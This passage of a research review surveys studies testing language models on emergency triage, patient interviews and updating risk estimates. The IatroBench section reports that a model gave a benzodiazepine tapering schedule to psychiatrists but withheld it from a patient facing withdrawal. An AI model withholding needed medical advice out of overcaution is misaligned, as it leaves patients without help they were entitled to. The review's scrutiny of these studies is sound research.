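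GPT-4o's errors also changed direction between hospitals. Without examples, it over-triaged 35% of the Korean patients and under-triaged 13%. In the American records, it over-triaged 11%, under-triaged 32%, and tended not to assign level 1. An expert panel labeled the Korean records and nurses on duty labeled the American ones, so the labels may explain some of the difference. Either way, a model that over-triages in one hospital won't necessarily err on the safe side in another. Giving the model similar patients as examples cut under-triage in the American records to 14% and raised over-triage to 18%.

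Adding written guidelines to the prompt and asking GPT-4o to reason through them reduced its accuracy on the American records to 51%. This conflicts with the German result, though the models, prompts and records all differed. A hospital would have to test such a prompt on its own patients.

### Small models trained on local records

A hospital can also train a small model on its own past decisions and run it on its own computers, so patients' records never leave the building. Lee and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, each with 8 billion parameters. After training on 689 patients from one Korean hospital, the models chose the right triage level for 65% and 63% of patients at another hospital. They did better than GPT-4o when it was given no examples, but worse than GPT-4o when its prompt included similar patients.

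An even simpler program, which combined a small medical language model with the vital signs, got 68% right on the American records, the same as GPT-4o with retrieval. It had 10,000 past patients to learn from there. With only the 689 Korean patients to learn from and a change of hospital, it got 48% right. Storing Qwen3's parameters in 4 bits each instead of 16, which saves memory, lowered its accuracy on the handbook cases from 69% to 43%.

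A small model can also memorise its training patients instead of learning a rule. Lansiaux, Azzouz and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, trained a model in Lille on recorded conversations between nurses and patients. They report that it agreed exactly with a panel of senior physicians in 90% of cases, far more often than the triage nurses did. But it was right about all of its training patients and only about half of the others. Since 80% of the patients were in the training group, pooling the two groups would give about 90%. The reported figure therefore probably includes patients used in training, and 50% is a better estimate of the model's accuracy on new patients.

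The Lille researchers had usable recordings for only 657 of 73,236 visits, and fewer than ten volunteer nurses made those recordings. Four of the 657 patients were in the most urgent class, and only one of those was outside the training group. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about the patients for whom a triage error is most dangerous.

### Checking against what happened next

Wong and Wong also compared triage levels with later events for the 226 patients they could follow. Thirteen had a life-threatening course, such as emergency surgery, dangerously abnormal vital signs or death. Another 117 needed hospital admission or substantial treatment, and 96 needed neither. The researchers counted a patient as flagged if the triage level was one of the three most urgent of the five.

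| | Nurses on duty | Model alone | Model with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious course, flagged (of 130) | 117 | 122 | 124 |
| Mild course, not flagged (of 96) | 78 | 66 | 77 |

With retrieval, the model caught seven more of the serious cases than the nurses did and flagged only one more of the mild ones, which suggests that it may be better than the original triage. However, the seven additional serious cases all came from the middle group, because neither the nurses nor the model put any of the 13 life-threatening cases in the lowest two levels. Thirteen patients are also too few to show that the model is safe, since finding no misses among them is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 25%.

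The researchers then gave each error a penalty: 5 for a life-threatening case placed in the lowest two levels, 2 for any other serious case placed there, and 1 for a mild case placed higher. The nurses' total was 44, and the model's was 46 without retrieval and 31 with it. If the penalty for the other serious cases were above 2.4, the model without retrieval would also have a lower total than the nurses, so the ranking of those two depends on a value judgment. The model with retrieval would come first at almost any plausible penalty, but its advantage over the nurses could be due to chance.

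Admission is also an imperfect sign of urgency, since a patient with a broken hip may need a hospital bed but still be able to wait an hour safely.

### Better at diagnosis, but not necessarily at triage

The modest agreement on triage levels seems to conflict with a well-known result from a Boston emergency department. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 with two experienced internists on 76 randomly selected patients. At three points in each visit, the model and the internists read the same record and listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing which ones the model had written. The table shows how often a list included the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

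| Information available | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| At admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available. But the study did not ask the model or the physicians how long the patient could wait. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), the record they read at triage already included the nurse's acuity level. The hospital had also admitted every patient in the sample, so the test included no one who had been sent home. Brodeur and colleagues themselves note that emergency decisions often centre on triage, immediate treatment and where the patient should go next, rather than on diagnostic accuracy. In the Science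 Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey made a similar objection to the press release, which said the model outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions.

A model can do well at diagnosis and badly at triage, or the reverse, because a diagnosis doesn't determine a triage level. If one patient with pneumonia is comfortable and another is struggling to breathe, a model that diagnoses both correctly still has to give them different levels. A nurse can also correctly assign level 2 to a newly confused patient without knowing whether the cause is an infection, a stroke or low blood sugar.

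The scoring also doesn't penalize a list for omitting a dangerous possibility that turns out to be wrong. If a patient with chest pain turns out to have acid reflux, a list with reflux at the top gets full marks even if it leaves out a heart attack, yet the possible heart attack is the reason to see the patient quickly. Brodeur and colleagues tested for dangerous possibilities separately, using 18 teaching cases. An earlier version of the model, o1-preview, typically listed 92% of the diagnoses that physicians considered too dangerous to miss, which was not significantly more than GPT-4 or the physicians listed.

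The two studies also used different reference answers. Brodeur and colleagues took the final diagnosis from the full medical record, including follow-up visits, so a model could be right where a physician was wrong. The Thessaloniki study used the level the physician assigned, so a model that disagreed was marked wrong even when the physician was mistaken. Part of the difference between the two results therefore comes from the tests rather than the models' abilities.

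### Differences between groups of patients

Good average performance can hide poor performance for some patients. Nurses' errors already vary between groups. In the study of 5.3 million visits, Sax and colleagues found that, after adjusting for other differences, Black patients were 18% more likely to be under-triaged than White patients, and Black men were 41% more likely than White women. Patients taking insulin or a related diabetes drug had a 30% higher risk of under-triage, often because they later needed sugar for low blood glucose.

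Researchers can test whether a model treats groups differently by changing only the patient's stated sex and race and checking whether the triage level changes. Lee and colleagues first reported such a test in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (2025). They took real American records and made 12 versions of each, combining two sexes with six racial groups. GPT-4o-mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and White men 3.05, where a lower level is more urgent. On average, Claude 3 Sonnet rated women as more urgent than men, and Black patients as more urgent than White patients.

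These differences mostly run in the opposite direction to the nurses' errors, and the researchers couldn't establish the cause. A difference between the sexes isn't always a mistake, since abdominal pain can mean a ruptured ectopic pregnancy in a woman but not in a man. The racial differences are much harder to explain medically. The sample was also small. The test began with 205 patients, but when GPT-4o-mini answered without reasoning first, its 12 group averages were all multiples of 1/65, which suggests that they cover only 65 patients.

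Lee and colleagues write that every model was biased, but they found no significant differences for o3-mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash. When they told GPT-4o-mini to reason before answering, the gap between Native Hawaiian women and White men shrank from about two-thirds of a level to less than a quarter. All these models are now old, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about current ones. However, a hospital could repeat the test cheaply on any new model.

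Models need separate tests on children because normal vital signs change with age. The models' apparent success with children in Thessaloniki was in choosing the paediatric clinic, which is easy for a model that knows the patient's age. *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* (Narang, Addo and colleagues, 2026) tested urgency directly by showing GPT-5-mini the notes of two children at a time and asking which child was more urgent. Williams and colleagues had compared pairs of patients in the same way in *JAMA Network Open* in 2024. Across 228,104 visits, GPT-5-mini was right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and it did better when the two children differed more in urgency.

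Retrieval and local training could bring nurses' disparities into a model, because both lead it to imitate past decisions. If a hospital's nurses have under-triaged Black patients, the most similar past cases will include some of those errors. Lee and colleagues tested the effect of patients' sex and race on models without past cases in the prompt, so their test can't show whether retrieval, the method that most improved agreement with staff, also copies staff bias.

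## Testing models with patients who describe their own symptoms

Hospital notes come from an interview in which a nurse has already asked when the pain started, disregarded the patient's guess that lunch caused it, and taken a pulse. People at home may leave out the most important detail because they don't know it's important, or write mostly about stress and barely mention their chest pain. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that whoever writes a test vignette has already done the mental work of triage.

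Interviewing patients is a large part of medicine. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 of them, the doctor's diagnosis from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one. Clinicians train to work with incomplete and disorganised information, and Ranji says in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that they still do this better than models. A model that takes over the interview also has to decide, after every message, whether to ask another question or give advice.

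### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested LLMs on symptoms described by members of the public. Between August and October 2024, they recruited 1,298 adults in the UK, in groups that resembled the national population. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios and imagined being the patient at home. They chose between self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, an emergency department and an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had influenced their choice.

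Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until all three agreed on the right level of care. The conditions ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Every scenario included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what to mention. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use anything they normally used at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, such as the NHS website. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

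| Model | Alone: right level of care | Alone: named a relevant condition | With a participant: mentioned a relevant condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

In their final answers, participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition and was about equally good at choosing care. Across all four groups, participants chose the right level of care about 43% of the time and tended to choose care that wasn't urgent enough.

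Accuracy in naming conditions fell steeply, from 95% when the models had the full scenario to under 35% with participants. On how soon to get care, the models were right only 56.3% of the time even with the full scenario, and for Llama 3 the further drop with participants could be due to chance. So these models would often have given the wrong advice even in a perfect conversation. Bean and colleagues say on their project's website that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment. The trial supports this for naming conditions, but the groups did not differ significantly in choosing care.

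The participants also weren't ill. A real patient can answer questions that a written scenario doesn't cover, but may be too frightened or confused to type a clear message. All three models are long out of date, so the trial is better evidence of how conversations fail than of how often they fail today.

### Where the information was lost

Alone, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, but they mentioned one in only about 69% of conversations with participants. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 of them the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant added more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked.

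Some models also focused on a misleading detail. One reply expanded on "pre-eclampsia" and another on "Saudi Arabia", although neither term was central to the case. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

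Participants then left about half of the remaining correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of those were right. Participants listed 1.3 conditions, and 39% of those were right, which is only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. To fix this, the model would have had to make clear which possibility mattered most and what to do about it, rather than ask better questions.

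The researchers didn't trace the choice of care through the conversations in the same way, so it's unclear how often a model recommended the right level of care and the participant chose a different one.

### Newer models and guided interviews

In several later studies, the model led the interview. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised study of SymptomAI with 13,917 people. Versions that interviewed people systematically before suggesting a diagnosis were more accurate than ordinary conversations led by the user. These versions also produced more accurate lists of diagnoses than clinicians who read the same conversations.

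*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared a structured assistant with a minimally prompted chatbot built on the same model. The participants were 802 American adults preparing for a doctor's appointment. Both clinicians and users rated the structured assistant higher, but their ratings weren't significantly correlated, so a conversation that satisfies a patient may not satisfy a clinician.

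Neither result shows that a guided interview improves decisions about waiting. SymptomAI's reported gains were in diagnosing everyday illnesses, and people preparing for an appointment have already decided to see a doctor. A clinic study of Google's AMIE, which Sivanathan and colleagues also describe, had 100 patients, but staff had already ruled out emergencies and a physician watched every conversation. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* tested whether newer models asked key questions before advising, with and without a short instruction. The paper presents this test, which involved no patients, as a demonstration.

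### When another question is worth the delay

A question is useful if the answer could change the advice. Its value is the expected harm from the best action now, minus the expected harm from the best action after the answer, minus the harm added by waiting. Protos used the same comparison to determine whether to keep calculating.

Suppose a man writes to a model at ten in the evening that he has had a headache since dinner, and asks whether he can wait until morning. Assume that 100 of every 10,000 people who send this message have a bleed in the brain. Leaving a bleed untreated until morning counts as 1 unit of harm, which builds up evenly over ten hours. A needless trip to the emergency department counts as 0.02. If all 10,000 people stay at home, the total harm is 100. If they all go in, it is 9,900 × 0.02 = 198. Based on this message alone, the better advice is to stay at home.

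But the model first asks whether the pain reached its worst within a minute. Suppose that 80% of people with a bleed say yes, and 5% of the others:

| Answer | With a bleed | Without a bleed | Chance of a bleed | Best advice | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 495 | 13.9% | Go in now | 495 × 0.02 = 9.9 |
| No | 20 | 9,405 | 0.2% | Stay at home | 20 × 1 = 20 |

Asking the question reduces the total harm from 100 to about 30. A one-minute wait for the answer adds less than 0.2, so the question is well worth asking.

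The man replies that the pain came on within seconds and that his left arm now feels weak. Suppose this raises the chance of a bleed to 60%. The break-even probability is about 2%, so another answer would change the advice only if it were at least 75 times as likely from someone without a bleed as from someone with one. No ordinary question produces evidence that strong. The model should therefore tell him to call an ambulance immediately, before asking whether he takes blood thinners, which the crew will want to know.

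Another minute of questions would add an expected harm of only 0.001. The greater danger is that he stops typing before he gets the advice. If one person in 20 did so and stayed at home until morning, the expected harm would be 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, or 30 times as much. Stopping after his first message would have done much less harm, because the best advice then was to stay at home anyway. So a model should give its advice before asking any questions if the best current advice is to go. If the best current advice is to wait, it can reasonably ask first, ideally adding a line of safety-net advice.

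Real conversations are harder because the model must choose among several questions. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a mathematical result that asking the most informative question at each step isn't always the best strategy. Two answers together may change the decision even if neither would alone.

### When models should ask: CARE-Bench

In CARE-Bench, Hua and colleagues reveal each case in up to three stages to test whether models ask for more information when they need it. At each stage, the right action is to ask a question, recommend self-care or monitoring, recommend non-urgent care, or recommend urgent care. GPT-5.5 judged which action each free-text reply conveyed.

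The researchers tested 11 models on 269 stages from 123 cases. They ran each stage once with only the patient's words and once with an added instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. The table shows how often the models took the right action, on average:

| Right action | No instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a question | 19.0% | 33.5% |
| Self-care or monitoring | 54.7% | 45.3% |
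| Non-urgent care | 47.8% | 73.4% |
| Urgent care | 72.9% | 75.8% |

When the models should have asked, they most often recommended non-urgent care instead, in 282 of 814 replies without the instruction and 338 with it. A patient who is told to book an appointment has little reason to keep typing, and may never mention the symptom that would have made the case urgent.

The instruction also changed the kinds of mistakes the models made, and the effect differed between models. Without the instruction, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to recommend professional care to 28.8% of the patients who needed it. The instruction cut this to 4.8%, but raised the model's rate of unnecessary or premature recommendations from 34.1% to 48.0%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it reduced the rate of unnecessary or premature recommendations from 61.8% to 35.0%, but raised the share of urgent cases the model missed from 15.7% to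 23.5%.

The 19% may understate how often models ask. When a user wrote only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?", ChatGPT-5.5 advised sitting down, listed more than a dozen reasons to call an ambulance, and asked its questions at the end. Each reply gets a single label, so a reply that includes a question can still count as a failure to ask. Hua and colleagues also limited replies to about 225 words, which may have affected 14.3% of the replies without the instruction and 4.0% of those with it. If the limit cut off questions at the end, some of the improvement may have come from shorter replies. Even without the limit, though, a dizzy person might not read far enough to reach a question at the end of a long reply.

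Models did better once they had all the information. In the public half of the test, with the instruction, they chose the right action in 73.9% of final stages, compared with 58.4% of all stages, though the mix of right actions also differs between the two. They got every stage right in only 34.9% of cases. A test that gives all the information at once would miss most of these failures.

### What ten rounds of questions find: ELICITED

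CARE-Bench reveals the next part of the story whatever the model asks, but in *ELICITED*, Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026) made the information depend on the model's questions. They took 4,041 emergency department visits from American hospital records and divided the facts known at triage between two language models. One played the clinician and could see the vital signs and some of the medical history. The other played the patient and knew the complaint, the pain, the medications and other history. A separate check compared each fact the patient revealed with the hospital record.

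Eleven models took the clinician's role for up to ten rounds of one question and one answer. In a separate experiment, all 11 read the same completed conversations and chose an ESI level, which the researchers compared with the recorded one. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Facts found by round 2 | By round 6 | By round 10 | Weighted kappa | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
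| GLM-4.7-Flash | 19.7% | 53.9% | 68.0% | 0.05 | 62.1% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 19.8% | 53.9% | 67.7% | 0.12 | 40.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 19.3% | 53.7% | 66.1% | 0.40 | 37.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 19.4% | 53.9% | 63.9% | 0.52 | 41.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 19.0% | 52.8% | 58.1% | 0.41 | 46.0% |

GLM-4.7-Flash found the most facts but was barely better than chance at choosing a triage level. Claude Fable 5 agreed best with the recorded levels but found fewer facts than several small models. Gathering information and judging urgency are evidently separate abilities, so a model's score on one is a poor predictor of its score on the other.

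The early rounds matter most in a time-critical decision, and the models performed almost identically in them. They differed only after round six, and those differences are hard to interpret because every fact counts equally toward the score. The average patient had about seven medication facts on record, so a model could raise its score by asking for a complete medication list when one question about sudden onset would have been more useful.

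The under-triage rates may overstate the problem, because nearly half of the patients were at ESI level 1 or 2, far more than in an ordinary emergency department. The nurses who assigned the recorded levels also had the advantage of seeing the patients. Level 1, which is for patients who need immediate lifesaving treatment, accounted for 17% of the visits. Many of these patients presumably couldn't have answered ten questions, as the simulated patients did.

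Zhu and colleagues also calculated the share of patients whom each model under-triaged by at least one, two or three levels. A level 2 patient placed at level 4 counts towards the first two shares but not the third. The ranking of the models changed with the size of the error. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 made fewer errors of several levels than many of the smaller models.

The researchers then checked whether models were less confident when they made a severe error, defined as giving level 4 or 5 to a patient recorded at level 1 or 2. Most models with enough of these errors to compare were about as confident in them as in their correct answers, or more confident. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident in their severe errors. A hospital using either model could have a nurse check low-confidence answers, but the averages don't show how many severe errors this would catch or how many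 correct answers the nurse would also have to check.

Simulated patients are a weakness of this kind of test. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with GPT-4o, the simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, well above the human figure. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients were right or all ten were wrong. The simulated patients' results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people found difficult.

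### Advice that doctors get and patients don't

A patient can supply every relevant fact and still get an incomplete answer. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on 60 scenarios in which good medical advice might conflict with a model's safety training. The scenarios included 22 pairs in which a layperson and a physician asked about the same problem.

In one pair, a patient has taken a high dose of the sedative alprazolam for three years and has ten days of pills left. Their psychiatrist has retired, and the next appointment is six weeks away. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a schedule for reducing the dose in all five replies to a psychiatrist but in none of the five replies to the patient. It did warn the patient about stopping suddenly and suggest ways to get a temporary prescription. The refusal is partly defensible because ten days is too short to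 come off the drug safely and no guideline supports the schedule in the benchmark's reference answer.

Gringras scored the harm from missing advice on a scale from 0 to 4. When Claude Opus 4.6 did the scoring with a detailed checklist, replies to laypeople averaged 0.38 points worse than replies to physicians across five models. When Gemini 3 Flash did the scoring with a different rubric, the gap was 0.22, and most of it came from Llama 4. For Claude Opus's own replies, the gap was 0.65 when Opus scored them and 0.06 when Gemini did. Gringras left the sixth model, GPT-5.2, out of the averages because it returned no text for a third of the physicians' questions.

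The judges disagreed mostly about whether a referral is enough. Gemini's rubric allowed at most 1 point of harm if the reply offered any workable next step, such as going to an emergency department. Two physicians who used the same rubric agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other. A referral may be all that patients need if they can get to a hospital tonight, but if they can't, a reply that only refers them leaves them waiting without help.

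A checklist of specific actions provides the clearest evidence of withholding. Models covered 68.9% of the actions likely to conflict with safety training when answering a layperson and 82.0% when answering a physician. For other actions, the figures were 71.2% and 72.9%. The paired questions also differed in wording and some medical details, so the asker's profession may not explain the whole difference.

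Laypeople got their first usable instruction sooner, after an average of 77 tokens (about 58 words), compared with 107 tokens (about 80 words) for physicians. In emergencies, the average was 43 tokens (about 32 words), or around eight seconds of reading. Gringras suggests that models give physicians the possible diagnoses first and laypeople the plan first. But the token count stops at the first instruction, even if a more urgent one follows, as it often did in AcuityBench.

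### Knowledge without a reason to ask

Sivanathan and colleagues argue that models have the knowledge needed to ask the right questions but no training objective that makes them do so. Training first teaches a model to continue text in the most probable way, then to give answers people prefer. A symptom the patient hasn't mentioned isn't in the text, and neither kind of training penalizes a missed bleed more than an unnecessary scan.

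Their example is a woman who reports a headache that began yesterday. She doesn't mention that it peaked within seconds as she lifted a suitcase, and the model doesn't ask. It suggests a tension headache or migraine and recommends routine follow-up. They also cite a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. When the researchers cut the history to 20% of its content, the share of cases that models identified as not yet possible to decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%.

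SymptomAI suggests that a developer can add a systematic interview without first building a more knowledgeable model. CARE-Bench fits this argument, since the models it tested rarely asked questions by default and did better when given the full story. ELICITED shows that models will ask relevant questions for ten rounds when their role requires it.

But a model that knows the medicine may still not know what to ask. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a test in which prompting models to gather more history lowered their diagnostic accuracy by up to 11.3%. GLM-4.7-Flash gathered plenty of facts but couldn't judge urgency from them. Communication also failed in the Oxford trial, where many participants didn't use a correct suggestion that the model had already made.

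The explanation from training is harder to test, because none of these studies changed how a model was trained. Gringras similarly proposes that models withhold advice because training punishes harmful statements more than harmful omissions. Gringras predicted a larger gap in models with more safety training but did not find one, though a test with only five models was unlikely to detect it. A tendency not to ask questions could also come from a product's instructions or from users who prefer a quick answer.

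A more direct test would use the same incomplete cases under three conditions: no instruction, an instruction to ask before advising, and a stated penalty for missing an emergency. If the instruction or the penalty led models to ask the question most likely to change the advice, their main problem would be the lack of a reason to ask. If they asked more questions but chose them badly, they would also lack the skill. CARE-Bench told models to be brief and action-oriented, but it tested neither the instruction to ask nor the penalty. The test would also have to count questions asked after the patient had already described an emergency, because a model that always asks first would delay the call for an ambulance.

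## Testing decisions that unfold over hours

Most tests so far hold the patient's condition fixed while the model decides, but waiting is risky because the condition can change. Suppose a man with pneumonia has a pulse of 105 and an oxygen saturation of 93% at noon. If his pulse was 125 and his saturation 89% at eight in the morning, he is recovering. If they were 85 and 97%, he is getting worse and may need oxygen by the evening. The noon readings are the same in both cases, so a test that provides only those readings can't measure whether a model would distinguish the cases if it also had the morning readings.

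A single snapshot also can't show why a model gave the right answer. A model that sends a patient with a twisted testicle to the emergency department may have learned only that rule, and not how the chance of saving the testicle falls from hour to hour.

### Cases that differ only in time

The simplest direct test would use pairs of cases that are identical except for how long ago the illness began or how long the patient would take to reach care. These invented pairs show what should change:

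| Patient | One version | Other version | What should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted testicle | Pain for 2 hours | Pain for 20 hours | The estimated chance of saving it, from about 97% to 43%, but not the advice to go now |
| Stroke symptoms | Began 1 hour ago | Began 10 hours ago | The expected benefit of a clot-dissolving drug, but not the advice to call an ambulance |
| Mild headaches | New this week | Unchanged for ten years | The urgency, which is lower for the old headaches |
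| Illness with a deadline at 6 hours | Hospital 10 minutes away | Hospital 4 hours away | The longest safe wait at home, from nearly 6 hours to 2 |

A long illness can be less urgent than a short one. The coding rules for *BayesBench* (2026), a test of how models revise their beliefs during a conversation, classify rapid progression as alarming and a long, stable course as reassuring. A model that applied one rule about duration to every disease would fail some of the pairs.

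The effect of distance on when a patient should leave depends on how the harm grows over time. If treatment must begin by a deadline, a patient who lives far away has to leave earlier. If the harm instead grows at a steady rate, a four-hour journey adds the same harm whether the patient leaves now or later. Distance alone is then no reason to leave sooner, and it makes a needless trip more burdensome. Pairs of cases like these could test whether a model's advice reflects how the harm from a particular disease grows.

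Researchers could also ask a model how the odds change with delay, for example the chance of saving the testicle after 6, 12 and 24 hours without surgery, and compare its answers with the published survival figures. If the model's figures were accurate but its advice didn't reflect them, more medical training would be the wrong remedy.

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run the paired test on language models or checked their estimates of treatment windows or of how a disease progresses untreated. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) points to the same gap. It draws on TIMER-Bench, which tests whether models put events in order and detect trends in patients' records. The rubric adds a score that TIMER-Bench lacks, for linking the patient's clinical course to a decision about care. This score still needs validation.

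Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing treatment windows in a study of stroke, *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*. They gave models real cases and asked them to choose between a clot-dissolving drug, mechanical removal of the clot, standard medical care and "not a stroke". The models chose correctly in 55% to 74% of 1,055 cases from one hospital, and in 69% to 85% when the researchers added a case summary, a short chain of reasoning steps and fixed answer options. Always choosing standard medical care would have been correct in 54% of cases.

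Half of those patients had symptoms for six hours or more, so the time since onset must often have affected the right choice. But the severity, the scans and the reasons to avoid a drug also differed between patients, so a model could often choose correctly without using the time. Changing only the hour of onset in each case would have tested whether a model used it.

In *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026), three models could use a simulator to predict how a sepsis patient would respond to a treatment before choosing one, but the predictions didn't consistently improve their decisions. Adding advice from sepsis guidelines made the decisions safer in most cases, but not always better overall. The researchers concluded that a model has to learn how to use such predictions.

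### Revising a risk estimate

A model that follows a patient for hours will usually have its own earlier assessments in the conversation. These could help it notice a trend or make it repeat an earlier mistake. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, tested which happens. They took the records of 1,000 intensive care patients who later needed a ventilator and 1,000 similar patients who did not, and divided the records into 6,580 snapshots. For each snapshot, a model estimated the risk that the patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours, once from the current data alone and once with its own previous assessment added.

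For the main model, Qwen3-8B, adding the earlier assessment made its estimates less accurate in 46% of the later snapshots and more accurate in 30%. The average error grew by 3.6 percentage points. The pattern was nearly the same when the researchers repeated the test with a different outcome, the need for drugs to maintain blood pressure.

But this model could barely do the task. Its AUROC was about 0.54 with or without the earlier assessment, close to chance. Its average squared error was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. The earlier assessment also raised its estimates by 9.5 points on average. Since half of the patients never needed a ventilator, some of the extra error may come from this general rise rather than from attachment to an earlier view.

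The average error also rose in the other seven models, though in some by as little as 0.4 points. Among the estimates whose accuracy changed, 53% to 60% became less accurate, depending on the model. All eight models were small or medium-sized, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and the larger ones weren't consistently better. The result is weak evidence about the much larger models behind the leading chatbots.

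Zeng and Zhang tested how much an earlier estimate influences a new one by keeping the current data the same and telling the model that its previous estimate had been 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. The new estimate was 26 points higher when the model was told 90% than when it was told 10%. So if a model had put a patient at 80% in the morning instead of 30%, its afternoon estimate would be about 15 points higher, even if the afternoon readings were identical. Some influence is reasonable, because an earlier estimate can carry information about the patient's past. But an estimate from a model that predicts little better than chance should get almost no weight.

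The researchers then kept the earlier estimate fixed and changed the patient's breathing measurements. The table shows the average change in the estimated risk, in percentage points:

| Size of the change | Breathing gets worse | Breathing improves |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | +16.4 | −11.7 |
| Moderate | +30.9 | −18.7 |
| Strong | +45.2 | −25.6 |

The model's estimate nearly always moved in the right direction, and it moved further when the change in the situation was larger. The model also reacted more strongly to bad news than to good news. Part of this imbalance arises because an estimate of 30% can rise by 70 points but fall by only 30. After the researchers adjusted for this, the imbalance reversed slightly for subtle changes but remained for moderate and strong ones.

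Extra caution about bad news belongs in the threshold for action, not in the probability estimate. A model that is slow to lower its estimate of the risk will keep a recovering patient in a bed that somebody else needs. Telling the model to look at the evidence first, or to avoid anchoring on its earlier answer, did not solve the problem. Accepting revisions only when the breathing measurements supported them made the revisions more reliable but far less frequent.

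Another option is to start a new conversation for each assessment, as Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026) did in *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*. After a burst artery has bled around the brain, part of the brain can lose its blood supply, usually between days 3 and 14. GPT-5.5 and two intensive care specialists estimated this risk three times for each of 201 patients, using the data available on days 1, 3 and 5. GPT-5.5 saw the earlier days' data but not its earlier answers.

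GPT-5.5's AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.75 across the three days, and the specialists' from 0.71 to 0.76. The model ranked patients better as data accumulated, but this could be due to chance, and the improvement shrank when the researchers accounted for when the complication had begun. The model gave false reassurance less often than the specialists did, which Ay and colleagues attribute to a more cautious threshold, not to better discrimination. About a quarter of the model's high-confidence predictions were wrong. The study also excluded everyone who died or moved to another hospital before day 5, so it provides little evidence about the patients who got worse fastest.

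### Relying on the opening complaint

Even within one triage interview, a model may fail to use information given later. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, stopped conversations between a nurse and a patient at five points and asked six models for an ESI level each time. The first stop came after four turns, when the patient had given the main complaint. Language models wrote most of the conversations from 425 hospital records, and clinicians wrote another 50.

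With the full written record, the models' weighted kappa was between 0.59 and 0.70. With the conversations, it was lower at every stop and didn't rise reliably after the first. Deleting the opening complaint changed the results, while deleting later parts made almost no difference. Moving the complaint to the end of the conversation restored the original score once the models had read it. This suggests that the models depended more on the complaint itself than on whatever they read first.

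The models could find the important facts in the later turns. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 picked out more warning signs for the sickest patients than for the mildest cases. Yet the four models whose probabilities the researchers could read gave the correct level less probability as the conversation went on, typically between a half and a sixth of its starting value. Turning on reasoning modes didn't help most models.

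In another experiment, the models and three clinicians could choose at each stop whether to commit to a level or wait for more of the conversation. Most models committed after a quarter or half of the remaining conversation, while the clinicians usually committed later. On the same 50 conversations, the clinicians' kappa was 0.89 to 0.94 and the best model's was 0.30. The clinicians' agreement is surprisingly high, given how often nurses' levels are wrong by other measures. The language models that wrote the conversations started from records with a known level, so they may have left clues that clinicians recognise. Such clues would make the clinicians look better than they would with real patients, but wouldn't explain why the models missed them.

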